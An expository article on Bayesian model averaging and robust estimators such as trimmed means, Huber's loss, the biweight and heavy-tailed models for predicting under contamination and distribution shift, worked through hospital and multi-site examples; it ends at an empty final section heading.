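# Bayesian model averaging and robust estimation under distribution shift

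## The problem and the two families of method

Bayesian model averaging and robust estimation are two families of statistical methods for predicting from results that disagree. Researchers use them when they have results from one setting, such as a clinical trial, a benchmark or a group of test sites, and need to predict what a treatment or system will do in another. The results they already have are the source data. The cases where the treatment or system will be used follow a deployment distribution, and any difference between that distribution and that of the source data is a distribution shift.

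In an invented example, nine hospitals test the same program for reading X-ray images, and each reports the percentage of images that the program read correctly. Eight of them report 78, 79, 79, 80, 80, 81, 81 and 82, and the ninth reports 60. The managers of a tenth hospital are about to install the program and want to know what percentage to expect. The plain average of the nine results is 77.8, which is lower than eight of them and much higher than the ninth. Without the ninth result, the average is 80. An analyst who favours model averaging would write down several accounts of how the nine results bear on the tenth hospital, work out how probable each account is given the data, and average their predictions using those probabilities as weights. An analyst who favours robust estimation would use a formula that gives less weight, or none, to a result far from the rest.

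### Bad data and changed conditions

Statisticians use "robustness" for two problems that call for different remedies. Contamination means that some of the source data comes from a process other than the one of interest. For example, a clerk at the ninth hospital might have filed an older program's results under the new program's name. Distribution shift can occur even when all nine results are sound, because the tenth hospital may differ from the nine that ran the test.

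Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, separate the two by when the trouble arises. Contamination precedes the analyst's decision and a shift follows it. In symbols, let P_interest be the distribution that the analyst wants to learn about, P_source the distribution that produced the data, and P_deploy the deployment distribution. Contamination is then the case P_deploy = P_interest ≠ P_source, and distribution shift is the case P_source = P_interest ≠ P_deploy. (They list overfitting, the error that comes from having too small a sample, as a further and separate problem.)

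Contamination has already happened by the time the data arrive, so the analyst can try to undo it by searching among all the data sets close to the observed one for the one that some parameter value fits best. Dropping the ninth hospital is a crude version of this. A shift has yet to happen, and the usual remedy in the literature that Blanchet and colleagues review is distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses the parameter with the smallest loss under the worst distribution within some distance of the data. One common form imagines an adversary who can reweight the observations within a fixed limit, and who puts extra weight on those that the current estimate fits worst. The ninth hospital would therefore lose weight under the remedy for contamination and gain weight under the remedy for shift, so an analyst who mistakes one problem for the other will correct in the wrong direction.

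Shifts also differ in kind. Let x be the input, here an image of a certain quality, and y the outcome, a correct or an incorrect reading. Their joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x). Covariate shift is a change in p(x) alone. Suppose that at every hospital the program reads 90 per cent of clear images correctly and 50 per cent of blurred ones. A hospital where three quarters of the images are clear will report 80 per cent (0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50), and one where only a quarter are clear will report 60 per cent. On this account, the ninth hospital's result is accurate, and it is low because an old scanner produces more blurred images. If half the images at the tenth hospital are clear, the right prediction is 70 per cent, which the analyst can obtain by reweighting clear and blurred images to match that hospital's mix. Neither the average of all nine results nor the average of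 the other eight is close to 70 per cent.

A change in p(y | x), the relation of outcome to input, is harder to deal with. Perhaps many patients at the ninth hospital have a disease that the program's developers never encountered, so the program misreads even clear images there. Reweighting by image quality would not fix this. The analyst has to judge whether the tenth hospital's patients are like those at the ninth or those at the other eight, and the nine percentages contain no information about this. They also can't rule out the clerk's mistake, because all three explanations lead to the same nine numbers.

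### Averaging over candidate models

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) starts from a list of transfer models, that is, candidate statements of how source results relate to deployment results. For the hospitals the list might contain "all ten hospitals share one true rate", "the ninth result is an error and the true rate is the same everywhere", and "true rates vary from hospital to hospital and the tenth is a fresh draw". The prediction would be about 78 under the common-rate model, about 80 under the error model, and somewhere near 78 with a much wider margin if rates vary. Write D for the source data, y for the quantity to predict and M₁, …, M_K for the models. The BMA prediction is

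p(y | D) = Σₖ p(y | D, Mₖ) p(Mₖ | D),

which is the prediction under each model times the probability of that model given the data, summed over the list. As Steel (2022), in *Bayesian Model Averaging and some applications*, points out, the averaging takes place at two levels, since p(y | D, Mₖ) is itself an average over the unknown parameter values within model Mₖ.

The weights come from Bayes' theorem:

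p(Mₖ | D) = p(D | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(D | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ).

Here p(Mₖ) is the model prior, the probability that the analyst gives to the model before seeing the data. The other ingredient, p(D | Mₖ), is the marginal likelihood. It is the probability of the observed data under the model, averaged over the parameter values that the model allows:

p(D | Mₖ) = ∫ p(D | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ.

The Bayes factor for two models is the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, and the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. Suppose an analyst assigns prior probability 0.9 to the common-rate model and 0.1 to the error model, and the nine results are 100 times as probable under the error model. The posterior odds for the error model are then 100 × 0.1/0.9, or about 11 to 1. This gives the error model a weight of 0.92 and the common-rate model, in which the ninth hospital counts in full, a weight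 of 0.08.

Because the marginal likelihood is an average over parameter values, a model that allows almost any outcome scores poorly, since it places little probability near the observed data. This automatically penalizes complexity, but the size of the penalty depends on choices that can seem minor. In the regression models that Steel describes, a number g sets how widely the prior spreads the coefficients. When two models fit equally well but one has an extra variable, that model's odds relative to the other are lower by a factor of √(1 + g), which is 10 for g = 99 and 100 for g = 9,999. The same change in g barely affects the coefficient estimates within each model, which equal the least-squares values times g/(1 + g), or 0.99 and 0.9999 respectively. Steel therefore warns that the prior can affect the probabilities of models far more than estimates within a model.

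Steel also states the main guarantee for BMA, which is that it predicts at least as well as any single model on the list. The guarantee assumes that the data come from the averaged distribution, which amounts to assuming that the list and its priors are right. An analyst learns nothing about a model missing from the list. Under misspecification, where no model on the list is true, the weight goes to the closest one as data accumulate.

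Model averaging can also account for uncertainty about which observations are outliers. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991), in *Bayesian analysis of outlier problems using the Gibbs sampler*, applied this idea to a much-used data set of Darwin's, fifteen differences in height between cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants. Two of the differences, −67 and −48, lie far below the others. In their model, each observation has a prior probability of 0.05 of coming from a normal distribution whose centre has shifted by an unknown amount. Each possible set of outliers is a candidate model, so fifteen observations give 2¹⁵, or 32,768, models. The Gibbs sampler alternates between two easy steps. It corrects the observations currently classed as outliers and draws values for the mean and spread, then uses these values to recompute each observation's probability of being an outlier.

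The results were less decisive than a look at the data would suggest. The most extreme value, −67, had a posterior probability of almost 0.40 of being an outlier, so it was still more likely to be an ordinary observation. The probability for −48 was slightly over 0.20, and the probability that the data held no outliers was 0.435. The estimate of the typical difference rose above 20.9, its value when the model allows for no outliers.

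### Estimators that limit the pull of distant results

The simplest robust estimator is the trimmed mean, which drops the same number of values from each end of the sorted data and averages the rest. Dropping one value from each end of the hospital data removes 60 and 82 and gives a trimmed mean of 79.7. The result would be the same if the ninth hospital had reported 10. The bad value still pulls the result slightly below 80, because dropping it from the bottom means also dropping a good value, 82, from the top. John Tukey, who did much to start the field, thought trimming was too drastic and proposed Winsorizing, which replaces each extreme value with its nearest remaining neighbour. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, recalls the surprise when trimming turned out to do just what Tukey had wanted from Winsorizing, which was to reduce the influence of extreme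 values without abolishing it.

M-estimators are more flexible. Let θ be a trial value for the centre of the data, and let z = (observation − θ)/s be an observation's residual, its distance from θ in units of a scale s. Analysts commonly base s on the median absolute deviation, which outliers barely affect. An M-estimate is the value of θ that minimises the sum of the losses ρ(z) over all observations. The loss ρ(z) = z²/2 gives the ordinary mean. An M-estimate is also a weighted mean in which each observation has weight w(z) = ρ′(z)/z, and software usually finds it by alternately recomputing the weights and the mean until both converge.

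Gagnon and Desgagné (2024), in *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, treat two losses as the classic choices. The loss that bears the name of the statistician Peter Huber is quadratic near the centre and straight further out:

ρ(z) = z²/2 for |z| ≤ k, and k|z| − k²/2 for |z| > k.

The weight is 1 within k and k/|z| beyond it. The usual constant is k = 1.345. Tukey's biweight goes flat instead of straight:

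ρ(z) = 1 − (1 − (z/k)²)³ for |z| ≤ k, and 1 for |z| > k.

The biweight gives an observation a weight proportional to (1 − (z/k)²)² when |z| ≤ k and zero otherwise, where k is usually 4.685. It is therefore a redescending estimator, meaning that as an observation moves away from the rest, its influence on the estimate grows, then shrinks, then falls to zero.

| Estimator | Weight at residual 1 | Weight at residual 3 | Weight at residual 6 |
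|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Biweight, k = 4.685 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0 |

Huber's weight for an outlier is inversely proportional to its distance, so the outlier's pull (weight times residual) stays at 1.345 however far out it lies. The biweight removes that remaining pull, but its computation is harder. Huber's loss is convex, so any local minimum that a search finds is also the global minimum. The biweight's sum of losses may have several local minima, so the answer can depend on where the search begins.

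Statisticians judge such estimators by three properties. One is the influence function, which measures how a very small amount of contamination changes the estimate. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* gives the standard definition. Replacing a small share ε of a distribution F with points at x gives F_ε = (1 − ε)F + εδₓ, and the influence function is the rate at which the estimate changes as ε increases from zero.

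For the mean, that rate is the distance of x from the centre, which has no upper limit, but for Huber's estimator it levels off. *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data* (2026) describes the formula as a clipped residual divided by a slope. For normal data with k = 1.345, the maximum rate is about 1.64 standard deviations. One per cent of contamination, however remote, therefore moves Huber's estimate by roughly 0.016 standard deviations at most, while one per cent at a distance of ten standard deviations moves the mean by 0.1.

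The breakdown point, which concerns large amounts of contamination, is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. One bad hospital in nine can do this to the mean, and in large samples the mean's breakdown point is zero. A mean that trims 10 per cent from each end has a breakdown point of 10 per cent. The median's is 50 per cent, and *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) cites the classical result that no location estimator can do better if adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate. A higher breakdown point is not always worth having. Huber considers it just as foolish to insist uncritically on values close to 50 per cent as to use a procedure uncritically when its breakdown point is below 5 per cent.

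When the data are clean and normal, a robust estimator is less precise than the ordinary mean. Its efficiency is the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the robust estimator. Both constants above, 1.345 and 4.685, give an efficiency of 95 per cent, which means that the robust estimator is about as precise with 100 clean observations as the mean is with 95. The median's efficiency is only about 64 per cent. Tukey held that a user need not care about differences between 90 and 100 per cent.

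The influence function and the breakdown point describe how far bad data can move an estimate of the centre of the distribution of interest, and efficiency describes how precise that estimate is when the data are clean. None of these measures takes the deployment distribution into account, so an estimator with the best possible breakdown point can still be badly wrong about the tenth hospital.

The choice of weights can matter a lot. Gagnon and Desgagné reanalysed an experiment that relates the average time rats take to get through a shuttlebox to the number of electric shocks they receive. With normal errors, the estimated slope is −0.61, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.85 to −0.38. With a Bayesian version of the biweight, it is −0.41, with an interval from −0.49 to −0.34, and the fitted line runs through most of the points. But Gagnon and Desgagné note that the trend may bend at low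 numbers of shocks, and that a non-linear model with uneven scatter might be worth trying next. If the trend does bend, some of the points that the biweight downweights are evidence that a straight line is the wrong model.

### Two lines of descent

Astronomers were using mixtures of normal distributions to describe measurement errors by 1886, but the modern study of robustness dates from 1960, when Tukey showed how much a barely detectable departure from normality could harm standard procedures. In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of his 1964 paper, Huber (1992) developed a theory for contaminated normal distributions and found that the most robust estimators, in a precise large-sample sense, lie between the mean and the median. Frank Hampel developed the influence function in work from 1968 and 1974. In 1970 and 1971 a group at Princeton compared some 68 estimators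 under about 40 combinations of error distribution and sample size. Tukey proposed the biweight soon afterwards, and the usual reference for it is his 1974 paper with Albert Beaton. Huber was never quite satisfied with the biweight. He thought that the influence it gave to outlying observations fell too steeply, and that it was popular because it looked smoother and simpler than Hampel's alternatives.

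Bayesians instead wrote the possibility of outliers into the model itself, an approach that George Box and George Tiao took in 1968 and Verdinelli and Wasserman later extended. Heavy computation limited its use for two decades. As late as 1980, a reviewer complained that such models worked only for small samples unless the analyst allowed for no more than two outliers. Simulation methods changed this in the 1990s, first the Gibbs sampler and then Peter Green's reversible-jump algorithm of 1995, which moves between models of different sizes. Economists can now average over the more than 10³⁰ regressions that 100 candidate variables allow by sampling from them instead of fitting every one.

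Box and Tukey argued over the two approaches. In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, Box (1979) called the emphasis on ad hoc robust estimators mistaken. He argued that every procedure implies some model, and that it is better to state the model openly, where others can criticise it, and then apply classical methods to it. According to Huber, Box thought that nobody should tamper with the data, whereas Tukey regarded robustness as a property of the procedure, achieved by weighting or trimming. Tukey advised routinely running both a classical and a robust analysis, and thinking hard whenever they differ by enough to matter.

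Much of this disagreement depends on three questions that proofs and experiments can address. Does averaging protect a prediction from a bad result as well as an estimator that gives that result no weight? Does averaging keep the data, as Box wanted, or does it give the discordant hospital so little posterior weight that the analyst has effectively deleted it? And can the analyst trust the model prior when nine hospitals' results cannot show which of them the tenth will resemble?

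## Proofs about discordant results: when averaging and downweighting agree

A short calculation shows how well averaging can protect an estimate from one bad result. Suppose nine sites test the same system, and each reports the difference between the system's score and a fixed reference score, with a standard error of 1. Eight sites report −1.4, −0.9, −0.5, −0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, which average zero. The ninth reports d. The analyst wants to estimate μ, the value the sites share, and to know how far the ninth result raises that estimate above zero as d increases.

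### One discordant site in nine

The analyst considers two transfer models. Model A gives all nine results the same mean μ and a variance of 1. Model B differs only in giving the ninth result an extra error with a standard deviation of 10, which raises its variance to 101. Model A has a prior probability of 0.9 and model B has 0.1. Both models use a flat prior for μ.

Both models weight each result by the inverse of its variance. Under model A the ninth result counts as much as any other, and the estimate of μ is d/9. Under model B it counts 1/101 as much, and the estimate is (d/101)/(8 + 1/101), which equals d/809.

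The probability of each model depends on how well it predicted the ninth result. The other eight results place μ near zero with a variance of 1/8, so the ninth result has a predictive variance of 1.125 under model A and 101.125 under model B. The Bayes factor for B against A is the ratio of these two normal densities at d:

√(1.125/101.125) × exp[(d²/2)(1/1.125 − 1/101.125)] ≈ 0.1055 × exp(0.4395 d²).

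At d = 2 the Bayes factor is 0.61. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1/9 gives posterior odds of 0.068, so the posterior probability of model A is 0.94. That probability falls to 0.07 at d = 4, where the Bayes factor is 119, and to roughly 1 in 87,000 at d = 6, where the Bayes factor is about 784,000. The BMA estimate is d/9 times the posterior probability of A plus d/809 times the posterior probability of B.

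| d | Probability of model A | Plain mean | BMA | Trimmed mean | Biweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.036 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 11.1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 |

The trimmed mean drops one value from each end, so it loses −1.4 along with d and stays at 0.20. Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 also gives 0.20 in every row. The biweight uses the known standard error as its scale, with k = 4.685. Between d = 2 and d = 6, BMA behaves much more like the biweight than like the plain mean.

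As d increases, BMA's estimate rises and then falls. This is because the distance that the ninth result could move the estimate grows in proportion to d, while the odds against model A grow with the exponential of d². For small d the growing distance has the larger effect, and the estimate reaches a maximum of about 0.24 near d = 2.6. Beyond that the falling probability of model A has the larger effect, and from d = 3.2 model B is more probable than model A. The biweight's estimate also rises and then falls, with a maximum of about 0.21 near d = 2.3.

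The resemblance ends in the last row of the table. BMA's estimate reaches a minimum of 0.0068 near d = 5.25 and then climbs again, because in model B the ninth result is still a measurement of μ, only a very imprecise one. By then the estimate is almost exactly d/809, which has no upper limit, and it passes the trimmed mean's 0.20 at about d = 162. This version of BMA has no better a breakdown point than the plain mean, since one bad result can still move its estimate any distance, although the result has to be about ninety times as far away to move it as much as it would move the mean.

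The 0.9 and the 10 were the analyst's choices, and other choices would move the point at which the estimate turns.

### A posterior probability that acts as a weight

The agreement in the table reflects a general link between mixtures and M-estimators. Frühwirth and Waltenberger (2010), in *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing*, started from a mixture of good and bad data with density

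h(x) = p f(x; μ) + (1 − p) g(x).

Here p is the share of good data, f is a normal density centred on μ with a known scale σ, and g is the density of the bad data, which does not depend on μ. The most likely value of μ maximises the sum of log h(xᵢ) over all observations. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives

Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢ − μ) = 0, where wᵢ = p f(xᵢ; μ) / [p f(xᵢ; μ) + (1 − p) g(xᵢ)].

By Bayes' theorem, wᵢ is the posterior probability that observation i is good. Rearranging the equation gives μ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, a mean weighted by these probabilities. The standard way to solve it is the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which computes the probabilities from the current μ, recomputes μ as the weighted mean, and repeats until both settle. Software uses the same loop to compute an M-estimate.

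The estimator is redescending whenever g has heavier tails than f. As an observation moves away, the normal density f shrinks exponentially in the squared distance. If g shrinks more slowly, the weight falls towards zero faster than the distance grows, so the observation's pull (weight times distance) also falls to zero.

To avoid specifying how bad data behave, Frühwirth and Waltenberger set p to one half and replaced g with a constant. They chose the constant so that an observation at a cutoff of c standard deviations is equally likely to be good or bad. The weight is then φ(r)/[φ(r) + φ(c)], where φ is the standard normal density and r is the residual in units of σ. For c = 2.5, the weight is 0.93 at a residual of 1, 0.20 at 3 and about one in three million at 6. The biweight gives weights of 0.91, 0.35 and 0 at the same residuals.

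They also added a temperature that controls how sharply the weight drops at the cutoff. At a very high temperature, every observation has the same weight and the estimate is the ordinary mean. As the temperature approaches zero, the weight becomes 1 inside the cutoff and 0 outside it, so outright deletion is a limiting case of weighting by a probability. Starting at a high temperature and lowering it slowly also helps redescending estimators avoid the wrong local minimum. In a simulated sample of 364 good and 136 bad observations, with the two groups six standard deviations apart, there were two clear minima at low temperature, and cooling led the search to the right one.

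Frühwirth and Waltenberger then moved the two groups closer together. The estimate was still unbiased when the groups were five standard deviations apart, slightly biased at four and clearly biased at three. An observation that is only moderately wrong still has a fair probability of being good, so it keeps much of its weight. This also explains BMA's maximum near d = 2.6.

The link is exact only for the most likely value of μ when σ is known. BMA also averages over the possible values of μ, which changes the numbers somewhat. For the nine sites at d = 4, repeating the weighted-mean loop until it settles gives 0.022, while BMA gives 0.036. Unlike the mixture above, Model B centres its wide distribution on μ, so the ninth result's weight is its probability of being good plus 1/101 of its probability of being bad. That weight never falls below about 0.01, so the estimate eventually rises again.

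A related method infers a weight for each observation without any model of the bad data. Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2017), in *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting*, raise each observation's likelihood to a separate power and put a prior on the powers that keeps most of them near 1. With one such prior, a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, the most probable power for an observation with likelihood ℓ is (a − 1)/(b − log ℓ), which shrinks as ℓ falls. They proved that an observation's influence on the posterior mean then falls to zero as its likelihood does.

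Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated waiting times in a computer network, which average 5 when the network works and 50 when it fails. With a failure rate of 25 per cent, an ordinary model that assumes a single rate estimated the average wait at about 18. The reweighted model estimated 5 and gave observations from failures almost no weight. Wang and colleagues call 5 the correct answer, which it is for someone who wants to know how a working network behaves. But a user of that network will wait 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 50, or 16.25, on average, so if failures continue after deployment, the ordinary model's 18 is the better prediction.

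### Averaging over every set of suspects

Model B singles out the ninth site, but an analyst seldom knows beforehand which result to suspect. The analyst can instead consider every possible set of discordant results, as Verdinelli and Wasserman did for Darwin's plants. Nine sites have 2⁹, or 512, such sets. The Duke University lecture slides *Robust Bayesian Regression* (2017) show that two ways of writing these models are equivalent. One adds an unknown shift δ to each suspect observation, with a normal prior of mean zero and variance Vσ². The other leaves the mean alone and raises the suspect observation's variance from σ² to (1 + V)σ². The shifted observation has exactly this larger variance because the sum of two independent normal errors is normal, with the variances added.

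Treating every result as possibly bad does little harm if each has a low prior probability of being bad. Suppose that each of the nine sites has a prior probability of 0.1 of carrying the extra error, but only the ninth carries it. A sound site that reports 0.1 then has a posterior probability of about 1 per cent of being bad, and one that reports 1.4 has about 3.5 per cent. The wide model puts most of its probability on values far from the centre, so it gives an ordinary result a lower probability than the narrow model does.

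Real data show the same pattern. Duke University's slides apply the method to the stackloss data, a standard set of 21 observations from a chemical plant, while also averaging over the choice of explanatory variables. The posterior probability of being an outlier is 0.94 for observation 21 and 0.75 for observation 4. It is 0.24, 0.22 and 0.16 for observations 3, 1 and 13, and between 0.02 and 0.08 for the rest. The most probable single model makes 4 and 21 the only outliers, but its posterior probability is only 0.24. An analyst who deleted those two observations and analysed the rest as usual would be relying on one model that is probably wrong in some detail.

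In another example from the slides, which predicts body fat from waist size, the answer is clearer. One man, case 39, has a posterior probability of 0.95 of being an outlier, up from a prior of 0.02 for each case. The next highest posterior probability is 0.10.

Averaging gives this protection only if the list contains models that allow for bad data. In *Empirical Bayes Model Averaging with Influential Observations*, Hans, Peruggia and Wang (2023) studied the more common kind of BMA for regression, where the models differ only in their explanatory variables and all assume normal errors. In one simulation, the outcome rises by 0.5 for each unit of a variable that runs from −5 to 5 in eleven steps. They shifted a single outcome by up to 10 units in either direction and tracked the probabilities of the eight candidate models. Adding 10 to the outcome at −5 lowers the least-squares slope by 5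 × 10/110, or 0.45, leaving almost no slope. None of the eight models allows for a bad observation, so averaging over them can't correct the slope. Hans and colleagues instead tune the prior on the coefficients until the residuals are well behaved.

With very few results, averaging can also reveal a conflict that a single estimate would hide. In *Dealing with Duff Data*, Sivia imagines several laboratories that date the same ancient scroll, each with its own error bar. If two laboratories disagree by twenty error bars, least squares and the median both put the estimate halfway between them, at a value that makes both results very improbable. Sivia's first model treats each quoted error bar as a lower limit on the true one, and its posterior distribution has two peaks, one at each laboratory's answer. This is a fair summary, since one laboratory is probably wrong and nothing yet shows which.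 When a third laboratory agrees with one of the two, the other peak starts to disappear.

Sivia compared this cautious model with the mixture of good and bad data that Box and Tiao introduced. He fitted a straight line to simulated data with a true slope of 10 and some bad points. Least squares gave a slope of −1.5 ± 0.8, the cautious model gave 10.0 ± 1.7, and the mixture gave 9.7 ± 0.9. The mixture's uncertainty is smaller because it assumes that most error bars are right, whereas the cautious model treats them all as doubtful. Sivia warns that an analyst using either model may be tempted not to ask why the bad points occurred.

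### How heavy the tails must be

The slow second rise in the nine-site estimate comes from the normal tails of model B. Statisticians have replaced such tails with heavier ones, usually by using Student's t-distribution. This distribution looks like the normal in the centre, but its tails shrink as a power of the distance from the centre. The power depends on a number ν, called the degrees of freedom, and a smaller ν means heavier tails.

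The t-distribution is itself an average over models. Duke University's slides model each error as normal with variance σ²/λ, with a separate λ for each observation drawn from a gamma distribution whose parameters both equal ν/2. Averaging over λ gives the t-distribution exactly. Model B allowed two possible variances for the ninth site, whereas this model allows a continuous range for every site. An observation with standardised residual z has a posterior mean for λ of (ν + 1)/(ν + z²), which is its weight in the fit. Its pull on the fit peaks at z = √ν and then declines. The slides recommend 8 or 9 degrees of freedom, which puts the peak at about three standard deviations.

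Whether the outlier's effect disappears completely depends on what the analyst estimates. Desgagné and Gagnon (2016), in *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation*, distinguish two standards. A model is wholly robust if, as the outliers move to infinity, its posterior distribution approaches the one from the good data alone. It is partially robust if the outliers keep a significant but limited influence. In their regression through the origin, the model with t-distributed errors is wholly robust for the slope but only partially robust for the error scale σ.

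Gagnon and Desgagné explain the difference through the factor that one outlier y contributes to the posterior. For a distant y, the t density with scale σ is approximately its standard density at y multiplied by σ^ν. The standard density at y does not depend on the parameters, so it cancels when the posterior is normalised, but σ^ν remains. Each outlier therefore shifts the posterior towards larger σ, however distant it is. This would do no harm at the nine sites, because the standard error is known to be 1. When the analyst must estimate σ from the data, the extra factor makes the errors look larger than they are.

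Removing an outlier's influence completely takes extremely heavy tails. *Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) introduced a family of densities with a familiar centre, such as the normal, and log-Pareto tails, which shrink as 1/|z| times a power of 1/log|z|. With a tail of 1/|z|, dividing the residual by σ multiplies the density by σ, which cancels the 1/σ that every scaled density carries. The logarithmic term makes the total probability finite and hardly changes with σ at large distances. In the limit, the outlier's contribution to the likelihood therefore doesn't depend on the parameters. *Log-Regularly Varying Scale Mixture of Normals for Robust Regression* (2020) found that no finite mixture of t-distributions can achieve this.

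The component of a mixture that models bad data can sometimes have somewhat lighter tails. *Posterior Robustness with Milder Conditions* (2023) showed that, for the mixture of a normal and a heavy-tailed component, the posterior is robust if the prior for σ has sufficiently lighter tails than the heavy-tailed component, and that this condition is close to necessary. A very large σ would let even the normal component account for a distant observation, so the prior has to make such values of σ less plausible than an outlier.

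Even full robustness has a limit on how many observations can be outliers. Desgagné and Gagnon require the good observations to outnumber the outliers on each side separately. With 25 observations, their model can reject 16 outliers if eight pull the slope up and eight pull it down, but only 12 if they all pull the same way. As samples grow, the share of one-sided outliers it can reject approaches one half, the same limit as for the median.

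These theorems describe outliers that move off to infinity, but real outliers are at finite distances. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) covers both t and log-Pareto tails under commonly used priors. The proof guarantees that the posterior is close to its limit once the outlier is far enough from the line. The required distance is greater for an observation with extreme explanatory variables. Gagnon illustrates the result with twenty simulated points, raising the last one step by step. The normal model's line keeps rising with the point, while the t model's line does not. He notes that this protection requires simulation methods even for a straight line.

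### A robust estimator with no probability model

Not every robust estimator has a Bayesian counterpart of this kind. An analyst can try to turn a loss ρ into an error density by dividing exp(−ρ(z)) by the area under its curve. Gagnon and Wang (2024), in *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science*, show that this works for Huber's loss. The resulting density is shaped like the normal in the centre and has tails that fall as exp(−k|z|). With k = 1.345, it puts 23 per cent of the probability beyond ±1.345, compared with 18 per cent for the normal. Huber's estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate under this density, and a Bayesian can use the density like any other.

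The biweight's loss is flat beyond k, so exp(−ρ(z)) stays at about 0.37 there. The area under that curve is infinite, and no constant can scale it to 1. In a revision dated July 2026, Gagnon and Desgagné state as a proposition that an everywhere-positive density cannot be constant beyond a threshold, and give the proof only as "Trivial". Log-Pareto tails give a distant observation a weight that approaches zero, but no proper model with an everywhere-positive density can ignore the observation beyond a fixed distance, as the biweight does. Frühwirth and Waltenberger's constant density for bad data also has an infinite integral over the whole line.

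This matters for model averaging because a model's marginal likelihood depends on its scaling constant. A model without this constant has no marginal likelihood, so it can't be included in the BMA formula. Gagnon and Desgagné mention a workaround by Jewson and Rossell, which compares models by a score that does not involve the constant. However, this score is a substitute for posterior probability, so weights based on it would not be ordinary BMA weights.

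Generalised Bayes gives up the probability model but keeps the prior. It updates by the rule

posterior(θ) ∝ exp(−loss(θ, data)) × prior(θ),

which is Bayes' theorem when the loss is minus the log-likelihood. With the biweight as the loss, the posterior is proper as long as the prior is. Gagnon and Desgagné needed two adjustments to make this work. The biweight loss is bounded, so the fit would appear to improve without limit as σ shrinks to zero, and they therefore estimate σ separately beforehand. They also multiply the loss by 4.83, because otherwise the intervals would be about 2.2 times too wide in large samples. They chose this multiplier so that the intervals match those of a normal model when the errors really are normal. An ordinary posterior needs no such calibration if its model is right.

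In return, they prove that the influence of outliers on the posterior vanishes as they move away from the other data, provided that the separate estimate of σ is robust. Their estimate of σ has not been proved fully robust, although a small experiment suggests that it comes close. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* gives related results for posteriors built from M-estimators in general. The breakdown point of the posterior mean is at least as high as that of the posterior. When Huber's loss is used to estimate a centre under an improper prior, the posterior's breakdown point is one half, so the ends of an interval for the centre are as hard to corrupt as its middle. By comparison, the 5 per cent quantile of a sample breaks down when 5 per cent of the data are bad.

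Gagnon and Desgagné use two real data sets to argue that the difference between proper models and the biweight has practical consequences. One is from the shuttlebox experiment with rats described earlier. The normal model gives an intercept of 10.48 and a slope of −0.61, while the generalised-Bayes biweight gives 7.91 and −0.41. For a rat that receives three shocks, the predicted times are 8.65 and 6.68. A model with log-Pareto tails also disagrees with the biweight, because the outliers influence it considerably even when its tails are as heavy as a proper density allows.

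The shape of the weights helps explain why. The table shows how much weight each method gives an observation relative to one at the centre, computed from the formulas Gagnon and Desgagné list. Residuals are in units of each method's own scale, and the log-Pareto model is the version they use for the rat data.

| Method | Residual 2 | Residual 3 | Residual 6 | Residual 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal centre, log-Pareto tails | 1.22 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
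| Student's t, ν = 4 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Student's t, ν = 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Biweight | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

The log-Pareto model gives observations just outside its normal centre more weight than the normal model would, because its density has to fall steeply there to leave enough probability for its long tails. The rat data contain many outliers that are not very far from the other observations, so this extra weight lets them affect the fit. When Gagnon and Desgagné flattened the density slightly, which made it improper, the outliers no longer affected the fit.

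The table also accounts for an exception. Student's t with about one degree of freedom is a proper model, yet it gives nearly the same line as the biweight on the rat data. Gagnon and Desgagné did not expect this, since its tails are lighter than log-Pareto tails, and they attribute the result to the flatter shape of the density. They point out that analysts seldom choose so few degrees of freedom because doing so loses precision on clean data, and that the usual recommendation is about four. An analyst might therefore miss the good answer, but this does not show that no proper model could give it.

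Their second data set consists of 55 insurance payments, arranged by the year of the accident and the number of years until payment. The model has 20 parameters, so each is estimated from few observations. Of the five payments made five years after an accident, one is only 146,923 and the others range from 320,996 to 574,398. The estimated multiplier for payments with a five-year delay is 1.31 under the biweight and 1.09 under the log-Pareto model. The absolute differences between coefficients sum to 0.79 for the biweight and the log-Pareto model, compared with 1.09 for the biweight and least squares. The t models do worse here than the log-Pareto model, as the theory predicts.

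This evidence for the biweight is weaker than it looks. The 95 per cent interval for the logarithm of the five-year multiplier runs from −0.18 to 0.61, or 0.84 to 1.84 for the multiplier itself, and both estimates fall well within it. Gagnon and Desgagné identified the two outliers from the biweight's own residuals, then counted it in the biweight's favour that its fit was the closest to least squares without those two observations. An estimator that has already given two observations little or no weight is likely to pass that test. Nobody knows the true coefficients for either data set, and Gagnon and Desgagné themselves expect no significant difference between the methods under typical contamination.

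### Whether averaging keeps the data

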